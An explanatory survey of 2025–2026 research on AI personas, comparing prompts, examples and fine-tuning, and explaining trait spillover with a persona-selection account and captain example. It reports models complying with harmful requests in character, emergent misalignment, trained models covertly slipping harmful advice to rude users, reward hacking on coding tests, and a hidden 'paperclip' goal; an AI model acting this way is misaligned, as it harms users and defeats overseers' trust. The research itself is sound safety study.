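Almost all the characters described so far came from a prompt. A developer can also show a model examples of a character or retrain the model, and each method can produce a model that answers "I am Lord Voldemort" when asked who it is. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the methods to find out whether the model also behaves like Voldemort.

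### One villain, several methods

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the characters of Voldemort (the villain of the Harry Potter novels), Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless comparison, Curie. They induced each character with either a two-sentence system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) or up to 48 examples in the prompt, built around biographical facts. For Voldemort and Stalin, they also fine-tuned the model. In one version, called gated fine-tuning, the character is supposed to appear only when a pair of formatting tags surrounds the text. They repeated the prompts and examples, but not the fine-tuning, on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

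Each model then took 30 kinds of test, judged by GPT-4.1, and the results feed two scores from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth covers identity and rises when the model gives the character's name, doesn't call itself an AI or admit to playing a part, puts the character ahead of the ordinary assistant, and keeps doing so when told to stop role-playing. Value drift covers conduct and rises when the model complies with harmful requests it would normally refuse, gives in over a nine-turn conversation, or answers questions about power and morality in a malign way. In one drift item, the model writes a small Python program and then has to say whether its knowledge of the language has limits. A model fine-tuned as Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels.

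| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt, name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt, name and "answer in character" | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All the versions introduced themselves in nearly the same way. But when the researchers asked for help with abusing political power, the version made from examples refused, while the others gave advice, some of it in Voldemort's voice. A model's description of itself is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do, much as its questionnaire answers were a poor predictor of its decisions.

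Berczi and colleagues were surprised that a two-sentence prompt instilled the persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning. The result held under four rewordings and with Claude as a second judge, though one reader of their post doubted it, citing research in which prompting and fine-tuning differed considerably on adversarial prompts. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because the full prompt tells the model to answer every question in character, which is more or less the behavior the drift score measures. When the prompt gives only the name, drift falls from 0.64 to 0.18, less than half of what plain fine-tuning produced, even though the name alone gave a deeper identity than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning may therefore be less effective than prompting at making a model claim to be Voldemort, but more effective at making it act like him without being told to.

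The model matters as much as the method. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Claude seldom refused the identity questions, but it mostly answered them as itself. The researchers think Anthropic's character training probably explains this.

No configuration combined high drift with low depth, so in these tests a model's values never changed much unless it also took on the identity. This evidence is limited because every configuration was an attempt to install a named character, and two of the six components of drift can be high only if the model is speaking as that character. High depth with low drift was common. A persona called Thor, which had appeared spontaneously in models trained by the UK AI Security Institute, gave its name in all eight introductions and refused all 40 harmful requests. Curie was also adopted deeply with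 almost no drift, but the drift score counts only movement towards harm and would miss any other change in values.

Several early findings shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones. The rate at which Voldemort explained away his modern knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55. For the gated models, the rate of admitting to a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45, and the score on a probe that told the gated Voldemort to step out of character fell from 0.80 to zero. The scores in the table come from the open questions. Most other configurations had only eight samples per question, so small differences between them mean little.

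### Inferring the rest of a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation, which they credit to several earlier writers, of why facts about Voldemort's life would change a model's advice about politics. A model that learns to predict text has to learn what all sorts of people, fictional characters and machines would say next. Later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the character the user talks to. Whatever the model reads or learns about the Assistant is evidence of who it is. Evidence of one trait makes some characters more probable, which makes their other traits more probable too.

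Nora Pell's cabin shows how this works. Suppose that a model knows only two kinds of ferry captain.

| | Steady captain | Swashbuckler |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading the description | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a description says "bold" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an untidy cabin | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Before reading anything about Nora, the model should give her cabin a 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.30 chance of being untidy. Then it reads that she is bold. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a swashbuckler becomes

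0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60,

and the chance of an untidy cabin rises to 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.50. The prompt never mentioned the cabin. Stereotypes of captains can have the same effect, and on this account a stereotype is just a character that the model has met often.

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. For each example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests then expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who plants security flaws unasked is more likely to be malicious, so training on the code also makes the Assistant more malicious. If the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer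 has this effect. In the captain example, this is like giving both captains a 0.60 chance of the word "bold". The word is then no evidence of which captain Nora is, and the chance of an untidy cabin stays at 0.30.

Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That is a common motive in stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see what in Claude's training would have rewarded it.

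If models do infer characters like this, very slight evidence might be enough. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tried yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. A model prompted to be either safe or unsafe on one subject answered questions on that subject, then the nonsense questions. Radmard copied these nonsense questions and answers into a new conversation, without the persona prompt, and measured how the model's preference between safe and unsafe replies changed. In most cases, the preference moved towards the original persona.

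The experiment used two small models, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make the effect easier to detect, Radmard kept the questions whose answers best separated the two personas and measured changes in the probabilities of prepared replies, so the models may not have given different advice. There was no effect on Llama's financial advice. With Mistral, removing the persona prompt before the nonsense questions, while keeping the earlier advice in the context, consistently reversed the effect. Radmard suggests that the model becomes defensive on seeing dangerous advice it can't explain. That may be right, but an explanation that covers both directions needs a way to predict which one will occur.

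#### How much the model explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their explanation is. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that only runs the simulation, and all its goals belong to the characters. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might teach the model a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play someone who lies about them, or, whenever they come up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system is deceptive even though none of its characters lies, so studying the characters one by one wouldn't reveal the deception.

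Some observations count against the purest version of the theory. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless maths problem and a harmful task, and let the model continue the user's text. It wrote the outcome that led to the maths problem 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the model before its assistant training usually chose the two outcomes at close to equal rates. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the model writes as the user. Training also creates a small number of new internal features.

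They attribute other awkward cases, such as a model contradicting itself over whether 3 + 5 is 8, to a model trying and failing to play a sensible character. This is plausible in each case, but an explanation that can count any strange behaviour as bad acting is difficult to refute. They also expect that much longer training after the prediction stage could make models less like characters, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025.

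### The same trait by different routes

The theory is easier to test if it predicts how traits spread. In the captain example, boldness affects the cabin only by changing which captain is more likely. It shouldn't matter much, then, whether a prompt, a few examples or training supplies the evidence of boldness. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* checked this with 24 traits in three models. The researchers raised each trait with a system prompt, eight examples, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait, and then measured all the others. (Not every model could take every method.)

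Spillover was modest, with the other traits typically moving about a quarter as far as the target. Its pattern depended on the method. Spillover from fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.71 with spillover from fine-tuning other models, 0.58 with that from a system prompt in the same model, and only 0.42 with that from reinforcement learning. The study concludes that this challenges the strong form of the persona selection model. A defender could reply that the methods supply different evidence. For instance, fifty written examples of cooperation also provide a lot of evidence about tone and intelligence, while a reward for cooperation may favour answers that no ordinary person would give.

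Under Bayes' rule, inference should also work in both directions. "Bold" multiplied the chance of an untidy cabin by 0.50/0.30, or 1.67, and learning that the cabin is untidy multiplies the chance of "bold" by the same factor, from 0.20 to 0.33. Yet the effect of one trait on another correlated only weakly with the reverse effect for fine-tuning, at 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning figure is low even though exact symmetry was unlikely, since training on a trait isn't the same as observing it once and the study measured shifts on a different scale.

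Some of the side effects also fit no obvious character. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests and also more punitive, a combination found in few people. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the side effects from descriptions of the traits, its predictions correlated with the actual side effects at about 0.35 at best. The study ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the odd results may be noise.

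### Learning from characters in stories

In those experiments the model learned from the Assistant's own replies. *Story Imprinting* (2026) instead trained models on stories about two humans, which the Assistant wrote at a user's request and which never referred to an AI. The researchers then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations on different subjects.

The main experiment uses stories in which one character helps another with an everyday problem. In some of them, the person receiving help becomes insulting, and the helper, still friendly, starts slipping harmful advice into the answers. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which 100 (1.7%) contained this sabotage. A second model then played the user in 720 rude and 720 polite conversations with each trained model. When the user was rude, the Assistant gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% after training on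 harmless stories alone. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. It presented itself as an AI throughout, so its conduct changed without it adopting a new identity, a combination missing from *Personascope*.

Traits could also pass to the Assistant without examples of the behaviour in question. In another set of stories, a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets, but the narration hints that the helper dislikes the work, for example by describing fingers that pause mid-keystroke. The researchers removed stories that stated the preference outright. They then asked the model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone.

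| Training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over comforting | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference shown | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column is more interesting because the stories contained no puzzles, films or novels. A liking for spreadsheets extended to logic, as expected with spillover, but a dislike of spreadsheets hardly did.

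#### Which characters the Assistant takes after

The researchers tested which characters' traits the Assistant adopts by giving two kinds of character different habits. When someone says "don't", helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. In half of the runs, the habits were swapped. After training on equal numbers of both characters, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character, the rates were closer, at 30% for the helpful character's habit and 20% for the polite person's. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters', so the model had learned both habits and used the one that belonged to the character it was playing.

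The same method can show which characters the Assistant resembles. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name on items such as cups and sweatshirts, and filled it with either an elite university, such as Harvard or Stanford, or a less prestigious one. The Assistant adopted the habits of the elite-university characters 49.6% of the time and those of the other characters 21.7% of the time. The stories were otherwise alike, so the name must have made the difference. It is less clear that beliefs transfer in the same way. Before any training, GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity 16.3% of the time. This rose to 71.8% after training on stories in which elite characters argued for putting future generations first, but it also rose to 69.2% when the universities were assigned at random, so training on the debate itself accounted for most of the increase. The effect was clearer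 when elite characters argued the opposite, which brought the figure down to 44.8%.

*Story Imprinting* presents these results as a complication for the persona selection model, because a story about a human is no direct evidence about the Assistant, and an urge to mention bees isn't typical of any familiar type of person. A small change to the captain example accounts for this. Training on insecure code changes the top row of the table, the probability of each character. Training on a thousand stories in which swashbucklers hum when scolded would keep that row the same and add another, the probability that a swashbuckler hums. If Nora is probably a swashbuckler, she will now probably hum. The idea that models play characters is still tenable, but training can also change the characters, and a developer can't tell from knowledge of people which new habits a character has acquired.

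The stories are short, artificial and repetitive, and the training used little else. When the researchers trained a base model on the stories mixed with more ordinary text, the transfer was much weaker. Real training data contains helpful, well-educated characters with bad habits, but these experiments don't show how strongly they influence an assistant.

### How far a trained behaviour spreads

A behaviour trained under one persona may stay confined to it or spread to others. OpenAI reported a case in which rewards for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to mention goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model's default persona influences all the others. In their account, training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default changes this shared influence, so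 the behaviour spreads, while training under a more unusual persona changes only that persona.

One study fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and cheating on coding tests. It trained each model separately on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The narrowness of a behaviour is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. For example, Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and an average of 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

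Before any training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default, using 10,000 passages of web text. The further a prompt moved them, the narrower the behaviour later trained under it tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These correlations are strong for a measurement made in advance, but they don't by themselves establish a hierarchy. A prompt close to the default may also be close to most other prompts, and a behaviour would then spread because the prompts are similar, without any shared persona.

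Experiments that changed the personas are better evidence. The researchers first trained a model to answer web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, so the cheating was no longer confined to that prompt. All nine combinations of prompt and behaviour became less narrow. Some of this may come from the extra training, because a control that aligned two unrelated personas with each other also changed narrowness, lowering it by 9 points for flattery and raising it by 7.5 for cheating. Aligning personas with the default had effects about twice as large, lowering narrowness by 20 points for flattery and 19 for cheating.

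The theory also suggests a remedy, keeping the default persona unchanged while training another. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. Goblins then appeared in 61.0% of Qwen's replies under the training prompt but only 4.5% under others. In reinforcement learning on coding problems with an easily fooled grader, a model trained without the penalty cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, even when a prompt forbade it. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and was about as accurate. Zhao and colleagues caution that distance from the default predicts which behaviours will spread further than others, but not how far any one will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, so the same rule might not hold for a persona that builds up over a long conversation.

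#### A line between two subjects

Spread from one subject to another turns out to be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so on others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate *p* to Φ⁻¹(*p*), its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale the two rates fall close to a straight line,

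Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained).

For a given pair of subjects, models from different companies fell on roughly the same line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it. A developer can therefore make unsafe advice spread less by training more weakly, but the model will also learn less. Predicting each model's results from a line fitted to the others gave a median *R*² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, so the line is only a rough guide to unsafe advice in a new model.

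The slope β can depend on which layers are trained. It was 0.63 from medicine to home repairs when training changed only the first three layers, and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Suppose both versions give unsafe advice 50% of the time on medicine and 20% of the time on repairs. If the medical rate rises to 90%, the repair rate should reach about 49% with the steeper slope and 36% with the shallower one. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the rate on new subjects stayed about equal to the rate on the trained one.

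This result fits poorly with the strictest version of character selection, which treats training only as weighing evidence about what sort of character would give the answers in the examples. Early-layer and late-layer training use the same examples, so the harm should spread equally far. Perhaps late layers can learn "give bad medical advice" as a local habit, while early ones change something closer to the character. This explanation remains a guess, because Mukherjee and colleagues didn't find the same steady decline with depth when they changed activations directly instead of training.

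### Trait directions inside the model

If training selects among existing characters, their traits should be present in a model before anyone turns it into an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting persona vectors for evil, flattery, rudeness and humor from copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. A base model can't follow an instruction to be evil, so they described an evil man named Alex and asked the model what he would do.

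To test a vector **v**, they added it to the activations **h** at one layer while the model wrote:

**h** → **h** + *c*μ**v**/|**v**|,

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. If *c* is 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Useful vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the main training run, and these very early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. They may have existed sooner, since the method needs a model that can already write coherently. Humour developed much more slowly than evil and was barely detectable by the end.

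The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although that is well above what two unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training elicits personas rather than installing them. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about *The Assistant Axis*, whose main direction also exists in models before they become assistants. The evidence supports this for broad traits such as evil, but it doesn't show that every trait of the finished assistant was there from the start. For example, the bee-related trait in *Story Imprinting* clearly wasn't there from the start.

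Trait directions also give developers another way to build a character. *PERSONA* (2026) extracts a direction for each end of the Big Five scales, multiplies it to make a trait stronger, and adds or subtracts directions to combine or suppress traits. *Persona Cartography* (2026) does something similar with the model's weights. It trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to raise or lower one Big Five trait. If **W** is the model's weights and **A** and **B** are the changes made by two adapters, the combined model is

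**W** + *s***A** + *t***B**,

where *s* and *t* work like volume controls. A developer could make an outgoing and disorganised Nora by turning up an adapter for extraversion and another for low conscientiousness, with no description of her in the prompt. In six models from three families, the traits mostly rose steadily with the setting, the adapters' effects roughly added up, and the models kept their general abilities at moderate settings.

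Adapters' effects can add up without being independent. If the extraversion adapter also raises openness a little, combining it with other adapters adds that side effect to theirs. The adapters changed their own traits most, but they also affected other traits and behaviour beyond personality scores. Changing neuroticism changed how frustrated a model sounded when it couldn't solve a problem, and changing agreeableness affected flattery. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged still changed how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, by nearly as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.
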